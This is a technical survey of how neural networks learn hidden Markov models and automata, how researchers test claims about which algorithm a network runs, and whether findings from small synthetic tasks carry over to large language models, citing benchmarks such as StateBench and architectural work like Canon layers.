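Calculating beliefs is straightforward when the HMM's probabilities are known, but learning to predict from the symbols alone can be much harder, because an HMM can contain a noisy parity. Suppose an HMM emits n fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, then a label, and starts again. Its hidden state records how many flips it has emitted and whether the number of 1s so far at the relevant positions is even or odd. The label gives the final parity but is wrong 10 per cent of the time. For 40 flips, such an HMM needs at most 81 states.

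An observer who knows the relevant positions always knows the hidden state and can predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy, but a learner who doesn't know them has to solve a noisy parity problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. Kearns and colleagues used this kind of argument for probabilistic automata in 1994, and Mossel and Roch used it for hidden Markov models in 2005.

The argument concerns the hardest HMMs. Spectral methods, for example, learn many others efficiently from the frequencies of single symbols, pairs and triples. Their guarantees require at least as many symbols as states, but the parity HMM has only two symbols and more than two states. If at least three positions are relevant, every triple of neighbouring symbols is distributed like three fair coin flips, so these frequencies can't be used to find the relevant positions.

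### When a short window is enough

An approximate prediction often needs only the last few symbols. Suppose one observer of the two-state HMM starts out 99 per cent sure that the state is a, and another 99 per cent sure that it is b. After seeing five As, they assign state a probabilities of 96 and 95 per cent. Their starting beliefs, and anything that happened before the five symbols, now make little difference. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) uses this kind of forgetting to replace the full belief with one calculated from a short window of recent symbols, assuming that symbols reveal enough about the states.

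*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that a predictor using only the last I/ε symbols has an average excess loss of at most ε, where I is the mutual information between past and future symbols. This bound holds no matter how slowly an HMM forgets. The excess losses for windows of 0, 1, 2 and more symbols add up to I and never increase as the window grows, so the excess loss for a window of ℓ symbols can't exceed I/ℓ. In an HMM, all information from the past reaches the future through the hidden state, so I is at most the logarithm of the number of states. With two states, I is at most 1 bit, so ten symbols are enough for an excess loss of at most 0.1 bits.

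The parity HMM doesn't contradict this, because the bound applies to the average over all symbols. Guessing the label adds about 0.53 bits of excess loss once every 41 symbols, or 0.013 bits per symbol on average. A short-window predictor therefore does well overall but fails completely on the one symbol that can be predicted. The bound guarantees a lower average excess loss only for a window of about 490 symbols or more.

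A predictor that learns by counting can need a great deal of data even for short windows. There are 1,024 possible windows of length ten with two symbols, but about 10⁴⁷ with a vocabulary of 50,000. For n hidden states, Sharan and colleagues give the required sequence length as roughly the alphabet size raised to the power (log n)/ε.

### Which architecture learns these sources better?

Hu and colleagues compared a one-layer recurrent network with transformers of one to seven layers, training both on five million sequences of 120 symbols. The recurrent network learned every source at full length, faster than any of the transformers and at least as accurately.

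The depth the transformers needed depended on how quickly the influence of earlier symbols faded. For HMMs with random probabilities, a constant depth was enough. Other sources moved the hidden state around a cycle in an order that depended on the symbols, so the whole history mattered. For these, the sequence length a transformer could handle grew roughly exponentially with its depth, as expected if it composes maps in pairs. Training used the correct belief at every step as a label.

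In the hardest source, the symbols that moved the state were uniformly random, and the state was rarely visible. The transformers, trained only to predict symbols, all failed to learn this source, even over short stretches. Most of the training symbols carried no information about the state, and the informative ones depended on a long history, as in the parity HMM. Feeding the network's output back as input every 8 or 12 symbols greatly reduced the error on two of the easier cyclic and matrix tasks, but Hu and colleagues expect no such benefit for the hardest source because there are no correct intermediate beliefs to train on.

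Transformers have the advantage when the source is new in every sequence. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated random probabilistic automata, which can be rewritten as HMMs. They gave each network several strings from one automaton and had it predict further symbols from the same automaton. The test automata did not appear in training. Transformers clearly outperformed recurrent and convolutional networks.

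The two results are compatible because step-by-step updating helps with a fixed HMM that has a long memory, while predicting a new automaton requires the network to look up what followed similar contexts earlier in the sequence. Akyürek and colleagues found that the transformers' predictions were close to those of smoothed counts over short contexts, and that the networks had attention heads resembling statistical induction heads for several symbols. A transformer can therefore do well on random automata without inferring their states. Building such attention heads into other architectures improved their performance and reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 6.7 per cent on ordinary text.

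### Language models as observers

Language models trained on ordinary text can also predict HMM sequences given in a prompt. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 234 HMMs without further training. With up to 2,048 symbols of context, the models' accuracy approached that of a method given the HMM, provided that the source wasn't too random and the influence of its past faded quickly. In one detailed example, the models also did better than the standard Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the HMM's probabilities by repeated adjustment.

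In tests on real data, a language model given more than 1,000 earlier trials predicted the choices of seven mice in a visual task with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for an HMM-based model designed by neuroscientists. For rats learning to follow shifting rewards, it remained much less accurate than a specialised model. When the influence of past observations fades quickly, high accuracy doesn't show that a model tracks beliefs about the hidden state, because predicting from a short window of recent observations is nearly optimal.

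*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for beliefs inside six open models reading sequences from 40 HMMs. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. On two of the four HMM families, the activations contained more information about beliefs than the next-symbol probabilities could explain. To intervene on the beliefs, Balcells and colleagues fitted a map from beliefs to activations instead of inverting the probe, which should avoid directions where the activations barely vary. Installing another belief in the later layers moved the predictions towards what that belief implies, but installing random beliefs didn't have this effect.

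Probes also did surprisingly well on control sequences with only short-range dependence, which suggests that recent symbols alone account for much of the high R². The largest Qwen model tested typically predicted about as well as an ideal predictor with a memory of three to five symbols. The interventions may also work mainly through the part of the belief that determines the next symbol.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* that language models approximate a finite-window predictor. In one Qwen model, a probe could read the belief about the hidden state from the first layers, but changing the activations there didn't change the prediction as expected. In a small OLMo model, the belief was readable but interventions failed altogether. Of the alternatives to the true belief that they compared, a weighted combination of the last few symbols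 had the strongest effect on the output. This combination is a set of scores for the next symbol, so a strong effect is less surprising than it would be for a belief about the hidden state.

Interventions on the true belief also worked in the Qwen model's later layers, so the two studies differ more in their interpretations than in their measurements. The one-layer transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied add up corrections from recent symbols, and these corrections shrink as the symbols get older. This computation is both an approximate belief update and a soft finite-window predictor. Telling the two apart requires sources in which distant symbols still affect the prediction.

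In natural-looking text, much of the belief that a probe can read from a network may come from recognising the current state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text whose style depended on a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A ridge probe recovered the belief over those states, but its R² was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the same states without learning how they follow one another.

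## How sure can we be that a network runs the algorithm attributed to it?

A probe can find beliefs in a network that hardly uses them, and a weighted window of recent symbols can be mistaken for a belief about a hidden state. Both observations are correct, but each fits more than one algorithm. An observation is evidence for one algorithm only to the extent that it rules out the others. The table lists the usual kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

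| Evidence | What it can exclude | What a wrong attribution looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Very little on their own | A head attends to the right symbol, but later layers ignore what it collects |
| Probes | Algorithms that need a quantity no probe can find | The probe reads a quantity that the network doesn't use |
| Matching outputs on ordinary inputs | Algorithms that get those inputs wrong | Another algorithm gives the same outputs on every input tested |
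| Inputs on which candidates disagree | Every candidate that predicts a different output | The network runs an algorithm nobody listed |
| Ablation (removing part of the network) | Accounts in which that part doesn't matter | The part matters for a different reason |
| Swapping internal states between inputs | Accounts in which the swapped numbers have no such effect | The swap also moves a second quantity, which causes the effect |
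| Proof of accuracy based on the explanation | Gaps in the explanation large enough to change many answers | The proof mostly checks cases one by one and hardly uses the explanation |

The order isn't strict, because a single input can refute a candidate algorithm outright, which an ablation rarely does. But no input can distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output, so researchers had to intervene inside the networks that track permutations and predict Markov chains.

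### Legal moves without a board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect Four to show that a correct output can be weak evidence of the algorithm behind it. The board has seven columns and n rows. Players drop disks into columns until the board is full, so the state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A model could pick each column with probability 1/7, regardless of what has happened in the game.

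If n is 1,000, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 disks, and only one of these 1,001 possibilities is a full column. The share of states with no full column is therefore (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3 per cent. Every move is legal in these states, so the model almost always predicts a legal move without any information about the board.

Some states can be told apart only by continuations longer than one move. If a column holds 990 disks in one state and 995 in another, for example, six more moves in that column are legal from the first state but not from the second. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that some continuation distinguishes any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, but a test of single moves may miss the difference.

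Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations allowed after only one of them. The guessing model gets a perfect score on compression and zero on distinction because it treats all sequences alike.

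They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, where the state is the current intersection and the destination:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Separating continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
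| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first two columns of results suggest that the networks learned the map. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path network's share of valid trips fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 8 per cent.

However, the compression test is very strict. A pair of sequences fails if even one continuation passes the model's probability threshold, set at 1 per cent per turn, after one sequence but not the other. The random-walk network failed the test for half the states but still completed 97 per cent of its trips when half the turns were random. A low compression score therefore shows that a model is inconsistent, but not how much harm the inconsistency does.

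### Attention on brackets

Attention patterns are tempting evidence of a network's algorithm because they are easy to plot. In strings with several types of bracket, for example, each closing bracket must match the last unmatched opening bracket, so the only legal closing bracket after ( [ ] is the round one. A programmer would track the unmatched brackets with a stack, a list with the latest on top. An attention head that concentrates on the last unmatched bracket therefore looks like part of a stack.

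Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this task with uniform attention. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, the second can give matching brackets opposite contributions, which cancel in the average. In ( [ ] the square brackets cancel and the round one remains. If several brackets remain, the perceptron selects the deepest. The network gives all the right answers, but its attention pattern has no trace of a stack.

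The attention patterns of trained networks varied almost as much as the theory allows. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starting points on strings of two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth.

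How well matching brackets cancelled was more informative than where the heads attended. Among networks trained on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, those with poor cancellation did worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and penalizing poor cancellation during training improved accuracy. Cancellation depends on several parts of the network at once, so it can't be seen in any single attention pattern. Inspecting a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that two large transformers can share any chosen matrix and still compute different functions.

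### Two readings of the same network

Looking at all the weights doesn't guarantee agreement either. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compose two permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to check all of them.

Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to composing the permutations. In this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two with its ReLU neurons, and compares the product with every candidate answer. For the main representation in their network, a candidate's score equals the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and every other answer scores at most 2.

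The evidence for this account was extensive. Scores from this representation and one for parity explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with these scores alone lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. Removing the components needed for the proposed algorithm destroyed performance, while removing the supposed noise did no harm.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same architecture on the same task and concluded that the network runs a different algorithm. It found neurons that check where a single object goes, such as whether ball 1 ends up in cup 5. The first permutation moves ball 1 to some cup, and the second fills cup 5 from some cup. Ball 1 ends up in cup 5 exactly when these are the same cup.

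A neuron can check this by assigning the cups the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one cup's number from the other's; the answer is yes if the difference is zero. Each of the neuron's inputs depends only on where one ball goes or where one cup's new contents come from, so it is constant on cosets. The answers to twenty-five such questions, one for each pairing of a ball with a cup, identify the whole permutation. Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions, and the results were consistent with it.

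Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the same neurons. In the example, any five numbers would be constant on these cosets, but numbers that add up to zero also keep the neuron within the main representation. Removing such a neuron should hurt the network's performance under either account, so ablation alone couldn't settle the dispute.

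Neither account fully explained how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found that the neurons for all 25 questions share one numbering of the cups. Each neuron is active only if the cup that the second permutation empties has a higher number than the cup where the first permutation put the ball. When active, it counts against every candidate that puts that ball in that cup.

The correct candidate therefore gets no penalty, because the two cups are the same for each ball. For a wrong candidate, some of the differences aren't zero, but they add up to zero over all five balls because every cup's number is added once and subtracted once. So at least one difference is positive, and the candidate gets a penalty. Stander and colleagues had thought that extra neurons must recover the information that ReLU discards from negative differences, but in this arrangement one neuron per question is enough.

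### Testing an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly, then calculated the right answer's lead over the other answers in that network and the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

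Running the network on all 14,400 inputs took 2.2 seconds on average and gave its exact accuracy. An explanation is useful only if it gives a good bound with less computation. Under Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so one input is enough to find its lead, and the whole calculation took 0.75 seconds.

Across 100 trained networks, this account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent. The guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and zero for about half. Many of the networks with a guarantee of zero did not fit the account. In some, for instance, the neurons didn't share one numbering of the cups. Excluding the networks that visibly departed from the account raised the average guarantee to 91.7 per cent.

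The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of zero for every network. The representation account gave no useful bound either, because it does not explain what the ReLU neurons do. These results are only weak evidence against the two accounts, although a tight bound would have been strong evidence for either. The idealised coset networks did favour the right answers, but by a margin smaller than the possible error, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

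Interventions had the opposite weakness: they can't identify a network's mechanism if they also succeed on a network with a different one. Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before.

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable structure accumulated. A proof has to cover the worst case for all of them at once, which becomes a bigger problem as networks grow.

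### Extracting an automaton

For a network trained on strings, another approach is to extract the automaton it has learned and compare it with the intended one. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* checks whether the network accepts particular strings. It assigns two prefixes to the same state until it finds a continuation that the network accepts after one prefix but rejects after the other. The tests by Vafa and colleagues use the same idea.

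Once L\* has a complete automaton, Weiss and colleagues must check whether the network accepts exactly the same strings. They can't test infinitely many strings, so they build a second automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. When the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the L\* automaton was wrong, L\* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. Otherwise, the researchers divide the regions more finely.

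The method recovered the right automaton from networks trained on seven standard small languages in under two seconds each. It also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses with 100 per cent accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake within 400 seconds. The automaton extracted from this network had grown to 134 states when the search stalled, and it classified the training strings little better than chance. A failed extraction suggests that the network hasn't learned a small automaton, but it doesn't show what the network has learned instead.

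*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapted the method to transformers, treating the activations just before the output as the state. Transformers trained only on valid strings didn't learn the state that an automaton enters after an irreparable mistake. Some common accuracy measures never test that state, so a transformer can get a perfect score despite having learned the wrong language.

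The parity result shows how extraction itself can mislead. In two of three runs, the method returned the correct two-state parity counter. But the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of 100-symbol strings the extracted machines agreed with them only about half the time. The search had probably compared the machines with the transformers only on short strings, where the transformers were right.

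*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from the imitation. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states correspond to those of the recurrent network instead of the transformer's. Other work extends extraction to more kinds of networks and languages. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses recorded runs and can handle infinite alphabets. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extracts grammars for nested structures from any network that gives yes-or-no answers, including transformers. An earlier version queried only well-formed strings, so it couldn't detect how a network handled malformed ones.

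Da Silva and Yovine estimate the remaining error by random sampling. If a grammar and a network agree on 300 random inputs, one can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 1 per cent of inputs from that source. Errors as rare as those in *25.net* can easily fall within that 1 per cent. Exact checks are much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) converts language-model transformers into automata with numerical weights, but the computation required grows exponentially, making the method infeasible for practical models.

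Even a perfect extraction describes which strings a network accepts and not how it processes them, so it can't distinguish a network that tracks parity symbol by symbol from one that counts the ones.

### Tiny networks without a full explanation

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks meant as test cases for interpretation. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. At publication, the largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters.

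ARC judges an explanation by whether it yields a good estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights. The estimate doesn't have to cover the worst case, as a proof does. It should come at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

One family of recurrent networks reads a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest, which in a list of two is the smaller number. The two-number network has 10 parameters, and its output depends on comparing a·x with b·y, where x and y are the inputs. When x and y are close, the factors a and b differ by only about one part in 2,000, so the network errs only if the inputs are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would take tens of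 thousands of inputs.

A network with 432 parameters, which finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy, was much harder to explain. ARC identified what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, stores approximately the largest number seen up to the previous step. These findings inspired a hand-built network with 99 per cent accuracy, but most neurons in the trained network had no counterpart in it. A design that does the task well is still only a candidate explanation of how the trained network works. ARC therefore set the trained network as a public challenge.

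### A procedure for a new study

These cases suggest a procedure for a researcher who wants to attribute an algorithm to a network:

1. Write each candidate as a program. Include uninteresting ones, such as a lookup table, a predictor that uses only the last few symbols, and a guesser that ignores the state.
2. Search for inputs on which the programs disagree, and run the network on them. Include unusual lengths and symbol frequencies, and pairs of sequences that reach the same state. If two programs never disagree, compare what they have to store along the way.
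3. Choose the number of random seeds in advance and report every run. If ten networks out of ten fit the explanation, up to 26 per cent of all such networks could still work differently, at 95 per cent confidence.
4. Before each intervention, write down the output that every candidate predicts. Then repeat the intervention on a network known to use another method, if necessary one with weights set by hand. If the result is the same, the intervention doesn't support the attribution.
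5. State beforehand what would count as failure. For example, the researcher might drop the attribution if swapping internal states gives the predicted answer in fewer than 90 per cent of cases, or if a network rebuilt from the explanation alone makes different mistakes from the original.

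## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

A large network may not use an algorithm found in a small one. Three claims about large language models need separate evidence: that they contain the same circuits as small networks, that they fail on the same problems, and that designs chosen using small tasks also improve them. For instance, a large model could fail to track a long list of swaps without containing any of the circuits found in small transformers.

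### Induction heads in language models

The best-known shared circuit is the induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed it as the main mechanism of in-context learning. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), the original evidence came from attention-only models with one to three layers. As induction heads formed, these models became better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th (tokens are words and word fragments). Removing the heads reduced this advantage.

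Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then names an eleventh country, the output of a function vector head encodes the task of naming the capital. To find such heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task and insert the average into a prompt with shuffled answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task. The task vectors that Gibson and colleagues swapped between Markov chains work in a similar way.

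Heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest heads of each kind except those that were also among the strongest of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy (accuracy on prompts like the one about capitals) about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads lowered it much more. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally, so anyone studying only small models would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in large ones.

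Induction heads do matter for other kinds of prediction. In the larger models, the advantage at the 500th token depended more on them than on function vector heads, although the difference shrank with model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between the two kinds of head, and removing induction heads did more harm towards the end of a text. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance.

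Some induction heads turned into function vector heads during training, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction circuit helps the model learn the more complex function vector circuit. If so, a circuit found in a small task could matter for how a large model learns, even if the finished model hardly relies on it.

These results don't show that language models contain the statistical induction heads found in Markov networks. The usual test repeats a random sequence of 50 tokens, so almost every token has occurred only once before. A head that copies from one match would therefore score the same as one that averages over all matches. The evidence for other circuits is also limited. Li and colleagues found permutation-tracking algorithms in pretrained models only after training them on permutations. When language models read hidden Markov sequences,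 a window of recent symbols may explain much of what probes find.

### A benchmark for state tracking

The November 2026 paper *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* looks for shared failures instead. In its benchmark, StateBench, a model reads a list of assignments to variables and has to give each variable's final value. Each problem has four versions, whose levels of difficulty are based on the components in the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. All four have the same number of variables and assignments.

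| Kind of update | Transformers trained on the task | Pretrained 7-billion-parameter models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a constant, x = 4 | Fail beyond the training lengths | Do well | Do well |
| Overwriting, x = 4 and later x = 2 | Fail beyond the training lengths | About 90% | Do well |
| Changing a variable by a fixed amount, x = x + 5 | Fail beyond the training lengths | Not reliable | Fall to chance on long inputs |
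| Swapping x and y | Don't fully learn the training lengths | At chance at every length | Fall to chance on long inputs |

The frontier models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The transformers in the second column had 275 million parameters and were trained on inputs of up to 256 assignments. Those with rotary position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times that length, while those without position encodings lost accuracy as soon as inputs exceeded it.

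The order of difficulty fits the theory of automata, but the limits of the architecture don't explain all the failures. One of the two 7-billion-parameter models combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. Such layers can track any finite automaton, yet this model did no better than chance on swaps, even for short inputs. Smaller networks of the same design learned swaps when trained on them directly, so the pretrained model seems to lack suitable training.

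The wording of a problem also mattered a lot. Small pretrained models were nearly perfect at the easiest level when the text described the variables as "magic numbers", but close to chance when it described the same updates as changes to spreadsheet cells. The table shows each pretrained model's score on its best format out of six, so these scores somewhat overstate the models' typical performance.

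### Written steps and tools

The benchmark's results don't show how much written reasoning or tools would help. The paper calls the frontier models reasoning models, but doesn't say how much they could write before answering or whether they could run code.

Writing out the steps lets small transformers track permutations of five objects, so it should help here too. Long problems would still require very high accuracy at each step. If a model gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time, it has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing 64,000.

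A model that can run code could avoid this problem by turning the assignments into a program, and the computer would then track the variables exactly. The failure would matter much less in practice for such tasks, although the model itself would be no better at tracking states. This prediction is based on how the problems are built, and nobody has yet tested it on StateBench.

### Choosing an architecture on synthetic tasks

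Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used five synthetic tasks to compare architectures, mostly in networks no larger than the smallest GPT-2. The networks had to follow a chain of links through a shuffled list, find everything an item depends on, memorise invented biographies, evaluate arithmetic expressions and generate strings from a nested grammar. They had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Allen-Zhu argues that a model that can do four steps internally and write out eight such results can complete 32 steps, but that only the number of steps it can do internally reflects the architecture.

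The main product of these experiments was the Canon layer, which adds to each position a weighted sum of what it and the three positions before it contain:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Every number in h has its own set of weights, so a Canon layer can do the first step of an induction head without attention. With Canon layers, transformers learned to follow chains two to four times as long on the same training budget. Saving one attention layer can't account for such a large gain. In some runs the layers made no difference to learning single links but greatly improved learning of longer chains, so Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to faster learning of hard steps that build on easier ones.

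Canon layers also changed the ranking of recurrent designs. Gated linear attention, the simplest of them, went from clearly the weakest to about as good as Mamba2. Without its built-in operation for mixing neighbouring symbols, Mamba2 fell to the level of plain gated linear attention.

Most of these differences disappeared in noise when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. On one language test, changing the random seed alone moved scores by up to 4 percentage points. Allen-Zhu (2026), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, reports 64 larger runs, on one to two trillion tokens. The transformers trained on one trillion tokens had these scores:

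| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon layers | MMLU (a test of knowledge), without and with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 and 58.9 | 44.5 and 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 and 63.8 | 53.2 and 56.1 |
| 8 billion | 66.9 and 67.7 | 60.6 and 62.4 |

At each size, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter model needed about 30 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same MMLU score. Gated linear attention with Canon layers again outperformed Mamba2 and matched an improved Gated DeltaNet.

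The results at scale therefore pointed in the same direction as the small-task results, but the gain was only about one point on the benchmark average, compared with a large gain in chain length on the small task. The comparison is also imperfect because the transformers with Canon layers used less position encoding, so the scores reflect both changes, and because each setting had two learning rates instead of repeated runs with different seeds.

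Nearly all the large models lacked the skill that improved most on the small tasks, so it was hard to compare at scale. One test states that Ann was born in 1950 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, then asks for Bob's birth year. With three such pairs, guessing is right 33 per cent of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50 per cent of the time, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text. The other models did no better than guessing.

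The small tasks predicted a weakness that standard benchmarks did not reveal. In the synthetic experiments, recurrent models made retrieval errors that built up along a chain. Large recurrent models matched or beat transformers on the benchmark average, but they were less reliable at finding a single birth year in 500 tokens of text.

### Training on brackets before text

Synthetic tasks can also serve as training data. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers briefly on a formal language and then on ordinary English. They expected the formal language to help if it had nested structure and belonged to C-RASP, a class of languages that transformers can learn in a way that works on longer inputs.

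The best language consisted of matched brackets of many types that may cross, as in ( [ ) ]. A billion-parameter model trained first on these brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary run reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 per cent. Imitations with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples helped less, so the matching rule itself seems to matter.

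Training on strings that repeat their first half gave no benefit at any training length, random strings made the later loss worse, and too much training on brackets also did harm. The results are stronger evidence that nesting matters than that C-RASP does. Properly nested brackets of many types came second even though they are outside C-RASP, and they did better than brackets of a single type, which are both nested and within C-RASP.

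Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model reused what it had learned. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. When they kept only these heads after the English training, the model predicted text better than when they kept a random half. This is fairly direct evidence that circuits from a synthetic task can remain useful for language, but it doesn't show that models trained only on text develop the same ones.

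The size of the benefit is much less certain. The 33 per cent figure comes from a single run. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the experiment in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* with six languages, two ways of splitting text into tokens and three seeds per set-up. For their smallest models, the bracket training helped in all three runs for 20 of 48 set-ups, hurt in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for the other 22. English accounted for 7 of the 20 consistent gains. One combination of brackets and tokens helped in all six languages, so the effect is probably real in some settings. But a gain from one run is poor evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

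### Mixing synthetic tasks with code

In *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) mixed synthetic tasks into the training data of small code models. Python code made up 70 per cent of the data, and Rubin varied the rest. The table shows mixtures of programming instructions with 12 synthetic tasks, such as predicting a short program's output or planning a path. Each model received the same further training on programming instructions, then made 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

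| Synthetic share of the varied data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32 |
| 25% | 37 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 75% | 31 |
| 100% | 26 |

A model trained on Python alone solved 27. A small share of synthetic tasks therefore appeared to help, but replacing all the programming instructions with them removed the benefit. The differences are small. For all three other mixtures, which also included standard tests such as parity and copying, the 95 per cent interval for the gain over Python alone included zero. These intervals account for the choice of problems but not for differences between training runs.

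Learning a synthetic task well didn't guarantee a benefit for code. More training measurably lowered the loss on 10 of the 12 tasks, yet the model whose varied data contained only these tasks did worst. Rubin also tried a scheduler that gives more training time to tasks whose loss is predicted to fall soon. It cut the programming instructions to less than 5 per cent of the varied data, and the share of problems the final models solved was 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than for models trained on fixed mixtures.

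### Are small tasks a fair test?

Most of the small tasks use uniformly random inputs, and real text is far from random. This difference can change the results a great deal, since biased inputs make parities much easier and the choice of inputs affects which algorithm a transformer learns for a group. The StateBench paper partly addresses this by measuring the share of a program's steps at which changing a variable could affect the final output. The median was 8 per cent for the two easier levels of the benchmark and about 75 per cent for the harder ones. Real Python functions clustered at both extremes, so some code contains computations in which almost every step matters. But a short function can score high because it has no redundant lines, and the measurement doesn't show that real inputs resemble random ones.

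The networks are also tiny, so the findings may not hold for larger ones. The evidence that the Canon layer findings carry over comes from models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are still much smaller than the largest models. The importance of induction heads for few-shot learning changed with model size, which supports the concern. Frontier models still struggle with long lists of swaps on StateBench, but these results don't show that they fail for the same reason as small models.

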